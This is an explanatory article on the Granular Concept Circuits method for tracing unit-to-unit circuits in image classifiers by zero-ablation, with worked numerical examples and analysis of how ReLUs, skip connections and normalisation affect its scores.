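# Scoring connections between units of an image classifier by setting one unit to zero

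## Units, layers and circuits in image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "soccer ball". It computes these scores from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its output. Researchers in this field try to find which parts of the layers represent which visual content, and how those parts depend on one another.

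One way to measure how much a part of a network depends on an earlier part is to set the earlier part to zero, run the rest as before, and record how far the later part's activity falls. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) presents a method, abbreviated GCC, that chains these measurements into pathways through several well-known classifiers.

### Channels and activation maps

ResNet-50, one of the networks that Kwon and colleagues analysed, is an example of a convolutional image classifier. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces one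 channel, whose activation map is a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter and low elsewhere.

The main layers of ResNet-50 form four groups. The first group outputs 256 channels, each a 56 by 56 map of numbers. The last outputs 2,048 channels with 7 by 7 maps, so each number there covers a large part of the picture. The network then averages each of the 2,048 maps to a single number, and a final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of those averages, one per class. These sums are the raw class scores, called logits, which the softmax then converts to probabilities.

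A unit here is one whole channel, which many papers call a "neuron". Silencing a unit in the last group therefore means setting all 49 numbers in its map to zero.

The weights between two units sometimes form a readable pattern. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in InceptionV1, an older convolutional classifier, that each respond to curves of one orientation. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects such a unit to a simpler curve unit in an earlier layer, and the large positive weights lie along the curve that the later unit detects. The weights from earlier units for the opposite orientation are negative, so activity in those units lowers the later unit's activation.

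### ReLU, skip connections and the transformer's hidden dimensions

After the weighted sum, these networks apply the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have weights of 2 and −1 on two earlier units. If the earlier units have activations of 3 and 4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the unit's activation is 2. If they have activations of 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the unit's activation is 0. In the second case, setting the first earlier unit to zero lowers the sum to −4 but leaves the activation at 0, so the measurement shows no effect even though the weight between the two units is 2.

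A residual connection, or skip connection, carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output. He et al. write this as y = F(x) + x, where F is the computation inside the block. The network adds the two channel by channel, then applies a ReLU. If a channel enters with the value 5 and the block computes −2 for it, the output is 3. Each channel is therefore partly a copy of the same channel one block earlier, whatever the weights inside the block. A learned set of weights replaces the plain copy only where the number of channels changes.

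The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) has a different layout. It cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the ViT-Base model. A 224 by 224 pixel picture cut into 32 by 32 pixel patches gives 49 vectors. The model adds one more, the class token, and computes the class scores from its final state. Twelve blocks update the vectors in turn. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between vectors, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately.

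The feed-forward part expands the 768 numbers into 3,072 and compresses them back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is a hidden dimension, which Kwon and colleagues treat as the transformer's counterpart of a channel. A hidden dimension has one value per patch, so, like a channel, it forms a coarse map of the picture. Between the expansion and the compression, the network applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through. For example, GELU turns −1 into about −0.16.

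Transformers also need layer normalisation. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed replacing every value x in a layer with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the layer's values, computed separately for each input. A learned gain and a learned bias then rescale and shift the results. Because all the values share μ and σ, changing one value also changes the results for the others. For example, the values 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.63, so they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the 6 is set to zero, the mean drops to 2, while the standard deviation happens to stay the same. The results for the 2 and the 4 then rise to 0 and 1.22, although the 2 and the 4 themselves have not changed.

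ViT-Base applies layer normalisation to the 768-number vectors before each attention part and each feed-forward part. Silencing a hidden dimension in a feed-forward part therefore affects the normalisation only after the hidden layer has been compressed back to 768 numbers. ResNet-50 instead uses batch normalisation, which relies on stored averages once training is over, so silencing one channel does not change how the others are normalised.

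### Ablation: comparing two runs

Ablation compares two runs of a network on the same image, one with the network intact and one with part of it silenced. If a later unit has an activity of 7 in the first run and 4 in the second, the effect is a fall of 3. Because the image and the weights are the same in both runs, the silencing alone accounts for the difference. A correlation between two units over many images could not establish that one affects the other, since both might respond to the same thing in the picture.

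Silencing a unit means replacing its activation with another value, which need not be zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ablated parts of GPT-2 small, a language model, by replacing each part's activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. This keeps what is constant in the part's activity and removes only what varies. They considered zero arbitrary because later parts of the network may rely on an earlier part's average activation as a constant offset, and zero ablation also gave them noisy results.

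Removing one part at a time underrates any part that has a substitute, so a small effect does not prove that a part is idle. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the feed-forward blocks one at a time, the model still did its task well except when they knocked out the first block. When they knocked out all the later blocks together, it could not do the task at all. They also found backup attention heads (a head is one of the parallel components of an attention layer) that take on a function only when the heads that normally perform it are knocked out.

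Most ablation studies measure the effect on the final output in the second run, such as how far the logit for "zebra" falls. A researcher can also measure the effect on another unit. The source unit is the one the researcher sets to zero, and the target unit is the later one whose activation the researcher reads.

The two measurements can disagree. Suppose that silencing source A lowers target B from 5 to 1. If the later layers give B no weight for "zebra", the fall in B does not change the zebra logit. If B lowers that logit, the fall in B raises it. Wang and colleagues found this opposing effect in GPT-2 small, where disrupting two heads increased the model's preference for the correct name. A may also affect the logit through paths that bypass B.

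GCC measures a unit's effect on target units in the next layer under analysis and does not use the class scores to trace a pathway. This suits a search for visual content such as the sky behind a bird, which a classifier may represent without using it much to determine the class. For the same reason, a strong connection between two units is not by itself evidence that either of them influences the classifier's answer.

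A unit may influence a later component directly or through others in between. Wang and colleagues separated these cases with path patching, which replaces an attention head's signal with the one it produces on another sentence, but only along chosen routes. Setting a unit to zero removes its signal from every route.

### Why researchers look for circuits

Single units often can't explain anything on their own, because a signal may be spread over several units and one unit may respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars, but in the next layer the car signal is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds to lipstick and to boars,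 as well as units with one fairly clear meaning, such as lines. Two units with five meanings each have 25 possible connections between meanings, and a single number for the strength of the link cannot distinguish them.

A circuit is a portion of the network that researchers treat as carrying one concept or behaviour. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are the connections between them. Dreyer and colleagues suppose that polysemanticity arises because several circuits share a unit.

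Papers define edges differently. For Olah and colleagues, an edge is the set of weights between two nodes in adjacent layers, which anyone can read off the trained network. In GCC, the nodes are units, and an edge is a directed link that the method draws when measurements pass certain thresholds. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presented Vi-CD, a method for vision transformers. Its nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge is the contribution that one of these components adds to the input of another.

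Silencing a unit with four outgoing edges cuts all four, even if the circuit includes only one of them. Żukowska and colleagues can cut one of a component's edges and leave the others intact, which they count among the advantages of circuits made of edges.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can test a candidate circuit in two ways. The necessity test turns off the circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. If the output gets worse, the circuit is necessary. The sufficiency test turns off everything outside the circuit. If the output is preserved, the circuit can produce it alone. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if either of two pathways can produce the "zebra" output alone, both pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test. The results reverse if the zebra score requires both pathways together.

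Papers use "faithfulness" for success in either test, so readers have to check which one the experimenters ran. Wang and colleagues set three criteria that many later papers adopted. A circuit is faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. Faithfulness in this sense is sufficiency, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also describes it as a small gap between the full model and the circuit alone. The test is severe because circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) points out, and the experimenter corrupts nearly everything else.

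*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) also defines faithfulness as a circuit's ability to perform the task on its own, but it judges completeness by how well the rest of the model performs without the circuit, which amounts to a necessity test. Kwon and colleagues define faithfulness the same way, but their experiment silences the circuit and measures how far the logits fall, which tests necessity. For completeness, they silence an equal number of units outside the circuit. This does not test sufficiency either, because most of the network outside the circuit keeps running.

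| Work | Part silenced or replaced | Result in the circuit's favour | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | everything outside the circuit | the task survives | faithfulness |
| Żukowska and colleagues | all edges outside the circuit | accuracy survives | faithfulness |
| *Sheaf Discovery* | the circuit | the remainder fails at the task | completeness |
| Kwon and colleagues | the circuit | the logits fall | faithfulness |
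| Kwon and colleagues | an equal number of units outside it | the logits fall only a little | completeness |

In a sufficiency test, the units that are kept may preserve only part of the model's performance, or they may outperform the whole model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of language models, a set of 79 attention heads alone keeps about 60% of the intact model's margin on the task. On one type of label, a larger set of 189 heads alone has a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the whole model and −0.64 for a random set. The larger set may outperform the whole model because the silenced heads included some that worked against the answer, like the two in GPT-2 small.

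Both tests evaluate a finished circuit by the output. GCC builds its circuits from smaller observations, in which it sets one unit to zero and records which activations fall in the next analysed layer. No single observation involves the class scores or any later layer, which raises the question of what a researcher can infer about a pathway from a fall in the next layer.

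## From one silenced unit to a traced circuit

To build a circuit with GCC, the researcher silences a unit, keeps the units in the next analysed layer that depend on it and respond to similar pictures, and then repeats the process with each of those units. The method needs a trained classifier, a collection of images and a query image, which is the picture whose circuits the researcher wants to find. It produces a set of circuits, each starting from one root unit and running towards later layers.

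Kwon and colleagues divide the search into four steps. They pick the root units for the query image, connect one root to units in the next layer, continue from those units until they find no more connections, and then repeat this for each remaining root.

### Root units

A root unit is one that is unusually active on the query image. Kwon and colleagues accept a unit as a root if the query ranks in the top 1% of images in the dataset by how strongly they activate the unit. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, for example, the query would have to be among the 500 that activate the unit most.

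This rule compares each unit's activation on the query with its activations on other images, so it excludes the units that have high activations on almost everything. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.8 on the query and about 0.1 on most other images is a root, but a unit with an activation of 6 on every image is not.

To apply the rule, a researcher runs the whole dataset through the network once and stores the activation that separates each unit's top 1% of images from the rest. The same run provides the lists of strongly activating images that GCC needs later.

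The 1% is adjustable, and in the paper's supplement Kwon and colleagues suggest 10% for a broader search. This gives more circuits and more varied ones, but if a root is less active on the query, its circuit may be less relevant to the query.

Because the rule makes each unit a root for 1% of the images, an average image has 1% of the units as roots. For ResNet-50, which has 15,104 units in the layers that GCC covers, that is about 151 roots. Kwon and colleagues report far fewer circuits for their ResNet-50 examples, such as 17 for a picture of a scoreboard and 11 for one of a window screen. They do not explain the difference. Many roots may have no connections that pass the thresholds, or the researchers may have left out circuits that lie inside larger ones.

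### The sensitivity score

The researcher uses the root as the first source unit. They run the query image through the network twice, once with the network intact and once with only the source unit set to zero, and record the activation of every unit in the next analysed layer each time.

Let a be the activation of a target unit in the intact run and a′ its activation in the silenced run. The first equation gives the target's fall, d:

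d = max(0, a − a′)

When silencing the source raises the target's activation, a − a′ is negative. Kwon and colleagues set these negative values to zero because they want only connections in which the source supports the target.

The second equation divides each target's fall by the sum of the falls of all n targets. For target number j, the sensitivity score S is:

S(j) = d(j) / (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n))

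A source's scores therefore add up to 1. A score of 0.72 means the target accounts for 72% of the total fall in its layer, whether that total is large or small.

The sum must run over targets, because the algorithm of Kwon and colleagues handles one source at a time and compares a score for each target with a threshold. Their first equation leaves this unclear, since the sum has no index and the only index in the equation belongs to the source. If silencing a source lowers no target, the sum is zero and the score is undefined. A sensible implementation gives that source no connections.

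The measurement includes both direct and indirect effects of the source on the target. In ResNet-50, consecutive analysed layers are block outputs three convolutions apart, so the source can affect the target through any of the channels in between. In the vision transformer, there is an attention step between consecutive analysed layers, so silencing a hidden dimension can change a target elsewhere in the image.

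GCC silences only one source at a time, so it can miss units that substitute for each other. Kwon and colleagues consider testing every combination of units but reject it because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A layer with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. They describe silencing single units as a first-order approximation.

### The semantic flow score

A target can depend strongly on a source that responds to unrelated images. Suppose a unit for dog fur also slightly raises the activation of a unit for computer keyboards. On a picture of a dog, silencing the fur unit lowers the keyboard unit's activation, and the sensitivity score may be high if few other targets drop. A circuit with this link would be hard to interpret as representing one concept.

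Two units can be strongly linked even when the images that activate them most have little in common. Kwon and colleagues attribute such links to the network's non-linearity and added the semantic flow score to remove them. The paper's project page shows one root and two targets that both depend on it strongly. Kwon and colleagues keep the target that fits the concept "Fluffy Hair" and discard the other, which responds most strongly to images unlike the root's.

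For every unit, the researcher collects the k images in the dataset that activate it most. The semantic flow score, F, is the share of the source's images that are also among the target's:

F = (number of images in both sets) / (number of images in the source's set)

If each set has ten images and the sets share six, the score is 0.6. The score is the same in both directions when the sets are the same size.

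The semantic flow score requires no silencing and does not depend on the query image, so a researcher can compute it once for all pairs of units in neighbouring layers and reuse it for every query. It is a form of correlation, so only the sensitivity score gives evidence that the source affects the target.

Kwon and colleagues do not specify k. Their diagrams illustrate each unit with four of its top ten validation images, so 10 is a reasonable guess. With k = 10, the score can only change in steps of 0.1 and depends entirely on the images that activate the units most strongly. With k = 500, it also depends on images that activate them less strongly, and two loosely related units are more likely to share some of these.

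### The cut-off for the sensitivity score

When one unit is set to zero, most targets barely change and a few fall a lot, so the distribution of scores has a long right tail. To set the cutoff for this tail, Kwon and colleagues recommend the peaks-over-threshold method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large values.

In its usual form, the method starts from a fairly high level u, such as the 95th percentile of the scores. The researcher subtracts u from every score above it and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the differences. Under this distribution, the probability that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is:

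(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the tail and ξ describes how slowly it thins out. The researcher then chooses a small share q and calculates the level that only this share of all scores should exceed. If m of the n scores lie above u, the final cut-off is:

cut-off = u + (σ/ξ) × ((qn/m)^(−ξ) − 1)

For example, the last group of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units per layer, so about 102 scores lie above the 95th percentile. If u is 0.001, σ is 0.001, ξ is 0.3 and q is 0.5%, the cut-off is about 0.0043 and about ten targets should score above it.

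Kwon and colleagues recommend a percentile between 90 and 95, but they give neither q nor a formula for the final cut-off. They may calculate a second, higher level from the fitted tail, as in the example, or they may use the percentile itself as the cut-off, in which case the fit has no effect on the circuit. In a layer of 2,048 units, using the percentile alone would keep about 102 targets at 95 and about 205 at 90, so the two methods can give very different circuits.

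They tried percentiles from 60 to 95 and chose the upper end because lower values required more computation without a clear benefit in their silencing test. They also mention an alternative based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That rule usually treats a value as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this distance above the 75th percentile.

A percentile cutoff is relative, so if the researcher calculates it separately for each source, some targets will usually pass even when the source has little effect on any of them. The search then depends on the semantic flow score to end a path before the last layer.

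### The cut-off for the semantic flow score

When scoring connections by the overlap of images, Kwon and colleagues calculate the semantic flow score between the source and every unit in the target layer. They keep only the targets that score above the mean, so the cut-off varies with the model and the layer.

They avoided a stricter rule because it could remove valid connections in networks with many polysemantic units. For example, Dreyer and colleagues found a ResNet-50 unit that responds to both lipstick and boars. If five of its ten top images show lipstick and five show boars, a later unit that responds only to lipstick can share at most five of them. A cut-off of 0.6 would remove this connection however strongly the later unit depends on the earlier one.

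The average can be a very low threshold. Suppose that 20 of the 2,048 units in a layer each share three of ten images with the source and the others share none. The average score is then about 0.003, far below the 0.1 that a unit gets for sharing a single image. In a large layer where most units are unrelated to the source, the rule may require only one shared image.

Even one shared image is informative, because two random sets of ten images from 50,000 have only about a 0.2% chance of sharing one. Across 2,048 targets, however, about four would share an image by chance. These targets would enter the circuit only if they also had high sensitivity scores.

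In the text, Kwon and colleagues require scores to be greater than the cut-offs, but their algorithm also accepts scores equal to them. This usually makes no difference, except in a layer where no unit shares any images with the source. The average overlap is then zero, so accepting equal scores would let every target pass the overlap requirement.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the next layer has only five units, A to E. The researcher silences the source, measures the sensitivity score of all five units and compares each unit's top ten images with the source's. The researcher sets the cut-off for the sensitivity score at 0.2 by hand, because five scores are too few to fit the tail of a distribution.

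| Target | Intact | Source silenced | Change | Sensitivity score | Shared images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 | kept |
| B | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1 of 10 | too few shared images |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 2 of 10 | sensitivity too low |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | sensitivity too low |
| E | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 of 10 | sensitivity too low |

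The change for C is negative, so it counts as zero. The remaining falls add up to 1.25 (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.05). Dividing each fall by 1.25 gives scores of 0.72 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.04 for E, and only A and B exceed 0.2.

The five overlaps are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, with an average of 0.2. A is above the average and B is below it, so the method keeps only A. The circuit gains one edge, from the source to A, with a weight of 0.72, and A becomes the next source.

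### The tracing algorithm

The complete search for one query image works as follows:

1. List the root units for the query. Choose one, and start an empty circuit and a waiting list that contains only this root.
2. Take a unit from the waiting list and use it as the source. Set it to zero and calculate the sensitivity score of every unit in the next analysed layer.
3. Look up the semantic flow score between the source and each of these units.
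4. Keep the targets that pass both cut-offs. Add an edge from the source to each of them, with the sensitivity score as its weight.
5. Put these targets on the waiting list.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the waiting list is empty. The edges now form the circuit of this root.
7. Start again with the next root.

Kwon and colleagues list the two cut-offs as fixed inputs to their algorithm, but the average overlap differs from source to source, so the program must recalculate it in each round. It must also recalculate the sensitivity cut-off if each source has its own distribution of scores.

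A circuit branches where several targets pass for one source, and branches merge where the same target passes for two sources. Every edge leads to a later layer, so a circuit cannot contain a loop, and the search ends at the last analysed layer at the latest.

Searches from different roots often reach the same units. On a given query image, silencing a unit has the same effect whichever root the search started from. Kwon and colleagues therefore store the connections found by silencing each unit and reuse them when another path reaches that unit.

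Step 3 is ambiguous about which unit each target is compared with. In the text, Kwon and colleagues describe removing targets that are poorly aligned with the root, but their algorithm compares each target with the current source, which is the root only in the first round. They probably mean the current source. They define the cut-off by similarity to the source in the supplement, and they define the overlap as between source and target on a conference poster. Storing connections for reuse also makes sense only in this version, because a comparison with the root would give the same source different connections for different roots.

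Comparing each target with the current source, rather than with the root, lets the concept change gradually along a path, so the last unit may respond to something quite different from what the root responds to. Suppose that each unit on a path shares six of its ten top images with the next. The root and the third unit then share at least two images, but the root and the fourth may share none. Comparing each target with the root would limit this change, but it could also cut off paths in which a simple pattern develops into an object.

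### The layers in each network

The supplement lists the layers for seven networks, four convolutional and three transformers. Kwon and colleagues took most of the trained weights from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. For bird pictures, they used a separate ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Network | Analysed layers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | the output of every residual block, in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 16 |
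| ResNet-101 | the output of every residual block, in groups of 3, 4, 23 and 3 | 33 |
| VGG-19 | positions 1, 3, 6, 8, 11, 13, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 29, 32, 34 and 36 | 16 |
| MobileNetV3 | blocks in seven groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1 | 16 |
| ViT-B/32 | the feed-forward part of every block | 12 |
| Swin Transformer | the feed-forward part of every block | 12 |
| CLIP-ViT | the feed-forward part of every block in the image encoder | 12 |

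Swin and CLIP-ViT are vision transformers. Swin computes attention within small windows of the picture. CLIP-ViT is trained to match pictures with text, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a text for each class.

In the ResNets, a unit is a channel at the end of a block. Its activation is never negative, because each block ends with a ReLU. GCC does not treat the channels inside a block as units, and it omits the network's first convolution, which PyTorch places before the four groups of blocks.

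The sixteen positions listed for VGG-19, an older convolutional network without skip connections, are a mix of layer types. PyTorch's VGG code numbers every convolution, ReLU and pooling step (which shrinks the maps) separately, starting from zero. Ten of the listed positions are ReLUs. Positions 18, 27 and 36 are pooling steps, and positions 25, 32 and 34 are convolutions, whose outputs can be negative.

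The first thirteen numbers on the list are the positions of the ReLUs in VGG-16, a shorter network of the same family. The list may therefore contain a mistake, or the experiments may have used this mixture of layers. Anyone repeating the VGG-19 experiments will need to choose between the printed positions and those of the actual ReLUs, which are at 1, 3, 6, 8, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20, 22, 24, 26, 29, 31, 33 and 35.

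In this code, the ReLU that follows each of the three convolutions overwrites its input to save memory. A program that keeps a reference to a convolution's output instead of a copy would therefore hold the values after the ReLU.

### Reducing a map to one number

A convolutional unit has a whole map of activations, but the equations use a single number for each unit. Kwon and colleagues do not specify, in the paper or the supplement, how they reduce the map to that number. An implementation needs a rule for this to choose root units, measure how far a target's activation falls, and rank images.

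The average and the maximum are the obvious ways to reduce a unit's map to one number, but they can rank images differently. A unit in the last group of ResNet-50 has a map of 49 numbers. If a small detail in one image gives a 10 at one position and zeros elsewhere, the maximum is 10 and the average is about 0.2. If a large area in another image gives a 1 at every position, the maximum and the average are both 1. The first image therefore ranks higher by maximum and the second ranks higher by average. As a result, averaging may favour backgrounds such as sky, while the maximum may favour small objects.

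The order of operations also affects the measured fall of a target. Suppose that silencing the source lowers the target by 2 at one position, raises it by 1 at two others and leaves a fourth unchanged. Averaging these changes first gives a fall of zero. Setting the rises to zero before averaging gives a fall of 0.5. The second order follows the printed equation more literally, but it would record a fall even when the target's activity only moves from one position to another. Using a sum instead of an average does not change the score, because all maps in a layer have the same size and the number of positions cancels in the division.

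Transformers raise the same problem. A hidden dimension in ViT-B/32 has 50 values, 49 for the patches and one for the class token. An implementer has to choose a rule for combining them and also decide whether to include the class token.

### Transformer units before or after GELU

For transformers, Kwon and colleagues analyse the activations from the first linear layer of the feed-forward part. GELU comes directly after this layer, so their description, taken literally, means the values before GELU, but many researchers use "activation" for the values after it.

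Setting the source unit to zero before GELU has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting it to zero afterwards, because GELU maps 0 to 0.

Reading the target unit before GELU rather than after it can change the connection score. If silencing the source lowers the target from −2 to −4 before GELU, the fall is 2. After GELU, the target rises slightly, from about −0.05 to almost exactly 0, so clipping gives a fall of zero. Reading the values before GELU can therefore produce strong connections to targets that pass almost nothing on to the rest of the network. The ranking of images should differ less, because GELU preserves the order of positive values.

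### The number of forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network on one image. GCC first needs a pass for each image in the dataset, which means 50,000 passes for the ImageNet validation set. These results are reused for all later queries.

Each query then takes one intact pass, plus one silenced pass for each unit that becomes a source. A single silenced pass is enough to score all targets in the next layer. Units in the last analysed layer have no targets, so they never need to be silenced. Because the connections are stored, no unit has to be silenced twice, and a query needs at most one silenced pass for each unit in the earlier analysed layers.

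| Network | Units in the analysed layers | Most silenced passes per query |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 5,504 | 4,992 |
| ResNet-50 | 15,104 | 13,056 |
| ResNet-101 | 32,512 | 30,464 |
| ViT-B/32 | 36,864 | 33,792 |

The actual number of passes depends on how far the circuits spread. In ResNet-50, an average image has about 131 root units outside the last block, and each needs at least one pass with that unit silenced. Kwon and colleagues do not report running times.

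The units reached from these roots can lead to many more. Suppose 5% of the 1,024 units in a layer of the third group pass the sensitivity cut-off, and a tenth of these also pass the overlap cut-off. Each source then has about five targets. If paths never merged, one root would lead to 3,125 units after five steps, about three times as many as the layer contains. Paths therefore have to merge, and the program would repeat much of its work if it did not store connections.

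For each silenced pass, the program can reuse the activations of the source's layer from the intact run, set one unit to zero and compute only the next block. If the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 take about the same time, 13,056 of these partial passes require about as much computation as 816 full ones. A graphics processor can also run many of them at once, with a different unit silenced in each copy of the query.

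## What the score measures, derived from the network's equations

Kwon and colleagues interpret a high sensitivity score as a sign of a functionally meaningful connection between two units. How well this interpretation holds depends on the operations between source and target, such as ReLUs, skip connections and layer normalisation. They do not analyse these operations mathematically, but small examples with made-up numbers show how each one affects the score. The arguments about thresholds and saturation come from earlier papers on scoring a network's inputs. Those about skip connections, layer normalisation, clipping and division by the total have no published source and follow directly from the equations.

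### Zero-masking and the gradient at a ReLU

In the simplest case, one weight and one ReLU link the source to the target. The source's contribution, c, is its activation times the weight. The target's other inputs and its bias sum to r. The target's activation is ReLU(c + r) in the intact run and ReLU(r) when the source is set to zero.

Suppose c is 2 and r is −1.5. The target's activation is 0.5 in the intact run and 0 in the silenced run, so it falls by 0.5.

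Gradient times activation estimates the score without running the network with the source set to zero. The gradient is the rate at which the target changes when the source changes slightly. Here the ReLU is on, so a small change in the source's contribution changes the target by the same amount, and gradient times activation gives 2. This is four times the actual drop, because the target starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below 0.

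| Contribution c | Rest r | Target, intact | Target, source silenced | Fall | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| −2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The two measures agree when the ReLU is either on in both runs or off in both. When the contribution is positive and the target is active, the target's activation falls by the contribution or by its full value, whichever is smaller. Targets that are strongly active on the query image can therefore get higher scores than weakly active ones with the same weights. In the last row, the source keeps the target at zero. Only zero-masking detects this, but GCC discards the result because the change is negative.

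The agreement can be exact because a network of ReLUs and max-pooling steps is piecewise linear. As *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) points out, the gradient predicts such a network's output exactly if the change is small enough. But zero-masking is often a large change, especially for a root unit, which is by definition unusually active. Between two analysed layers of ResNet-50, the signal passes through three layers of ReLUs, and the two measures can differ if zero-masking switches any of them on or off.

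Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an exact relation. If a is the source's activation and every other unit in its layer stays fixed:

a − a′ for the target = a × (average gradient as the source goes from 0 to a)

The formula, activation times average slope, was derived for a network's inputs and class scores, but it also holds between units, because a unit's activation is an input to the rest of the network. In the example, let the source's activation be 2 and its weight 1. As the source rises from 0 to 2, the target stays at zero until the source reaches 1.5, then rises with a slope of 1. The slope is 0 for three quarters of that range and 1 for the last quarter, so its average is 0.25, and the score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Gradient times activation uses only the slope at the source's actual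 activation, so it gives 2 × 1 = 2.

The shortcut can also give a score that is too low. Suppose a target's activation is min(1, a), where a is the source's activation, so the target stops rising once the source reaches 1. When the source is at 2, the gradient is zero, so the shortcut gives 0, but setting the source to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0.

The shortcut, gradient times input, also jumps when the input crosses a ReLU's threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 9.9, gradient times input and setting the input to zero both give a score of 0. At 10.1, gradient times input gives 10.1, while setting the input to zero lowers the output by only 0.1. In this case, two nearly identical images would get similar scores from zero-masking but very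 different scores from gradient times input.

The term "first-order" has two meanings in this literature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order Taylor approximation, which predicts the effect of zeroing an input from the slope alone. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that actually zeroing one input captures the slope and all the higher terms, such as curvature, that involve only that input. For example, if a target computes a² + ab with a = 2 and b = 3, zeroing a lowers it from 10 to 0. The slope in a is 7, so gradient times input gives 14, and the curvature accounts for the difference of 4. Kwon and colleagues call their score a first-order approximation because they zero one unit at a time, although it is not first-order in the Taylor sense.

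### The copy in a residual block

In a ResNet, a source unit is a channel of the next block's input, x. Setting channel c to zero removes it from the input to the block's own computation, F, and from the skip path, which otherwise carries it unchanged to target unit c.

Suppose x_c is 3, and F_c is 0.5 whether or not the source is set to zero. Setting the source to zero then lowers target c from 3.5 to 0.5. This fall of 3 comes entirely from the skip path, not from the block's weights. If only one other target falls, by 0.4, target c gets 3/3.4 of the score, or 88%, and the other target gets 12%.

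Target c, the copy, gets a smaller share of the score in a wide layer, but still far more than average. If the layer has 1,024 units and the other 1,023 fall by an average of 0.004, their falls total about 4.1. Target c then gets 42% of the score, 750 times the average share of the others.

The semantic flow score is unlikely to remove this link. A target that is mostly a copy of the source tends to respond most strongly to the same images, so their overlap is high.

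The target does depend on the source here, so the link is real. But if a circuit follows the same channel number through several blocks, it may show only that the network left that channel unchanged. Such a circuit isn't evidence that the network combined simpler patterns into a more complex one.

*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) measured how often channels pass through blocks in a smaller network of the same family. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates it at the block's input and another that strongly activates the block's own computation, F, then divided the output's response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means that the input mostly passes through, and a low ratio means that the block overwrites it.

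In most blocks with a plain skip path, the ratios varied widely from channel to channel. Channels with higher ratios had smaller weights in the block's last convolution and normalisation step, which seems to be how ResNet18 passes them through. The final block also has a plain skip path, but all its ratios were below 0.25. If ResNet-50 is similar, the copy affects some links much more than others. But the generated images drive each part of the network to an extreme, so the ratios may be different for an ordinary photograph.

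Many of the mixed channels combine two versions of one pattern. Longon found channels that already respond to a small version of a shape at the block's input, and the block then adds a response to a larger version. For such a channel, the copy could dominate the score on a picture with the small shape, while the source might hardly be active on a picture with the large one.

There is no copy where a projection replaces the plain skip path. In ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, this happens between the groups, where the number of channels doubles. In PyTorch's code, the skip path there runs through a "downsample" step, which Longon describes as a convolution followed by batch normalisation. Each target receives a weighted sum of all the source channels, so setting channel c to zero can affect every target, and target c has no special connection to it. Longon found that overwriting dominates in these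 blocks in ResNet18.

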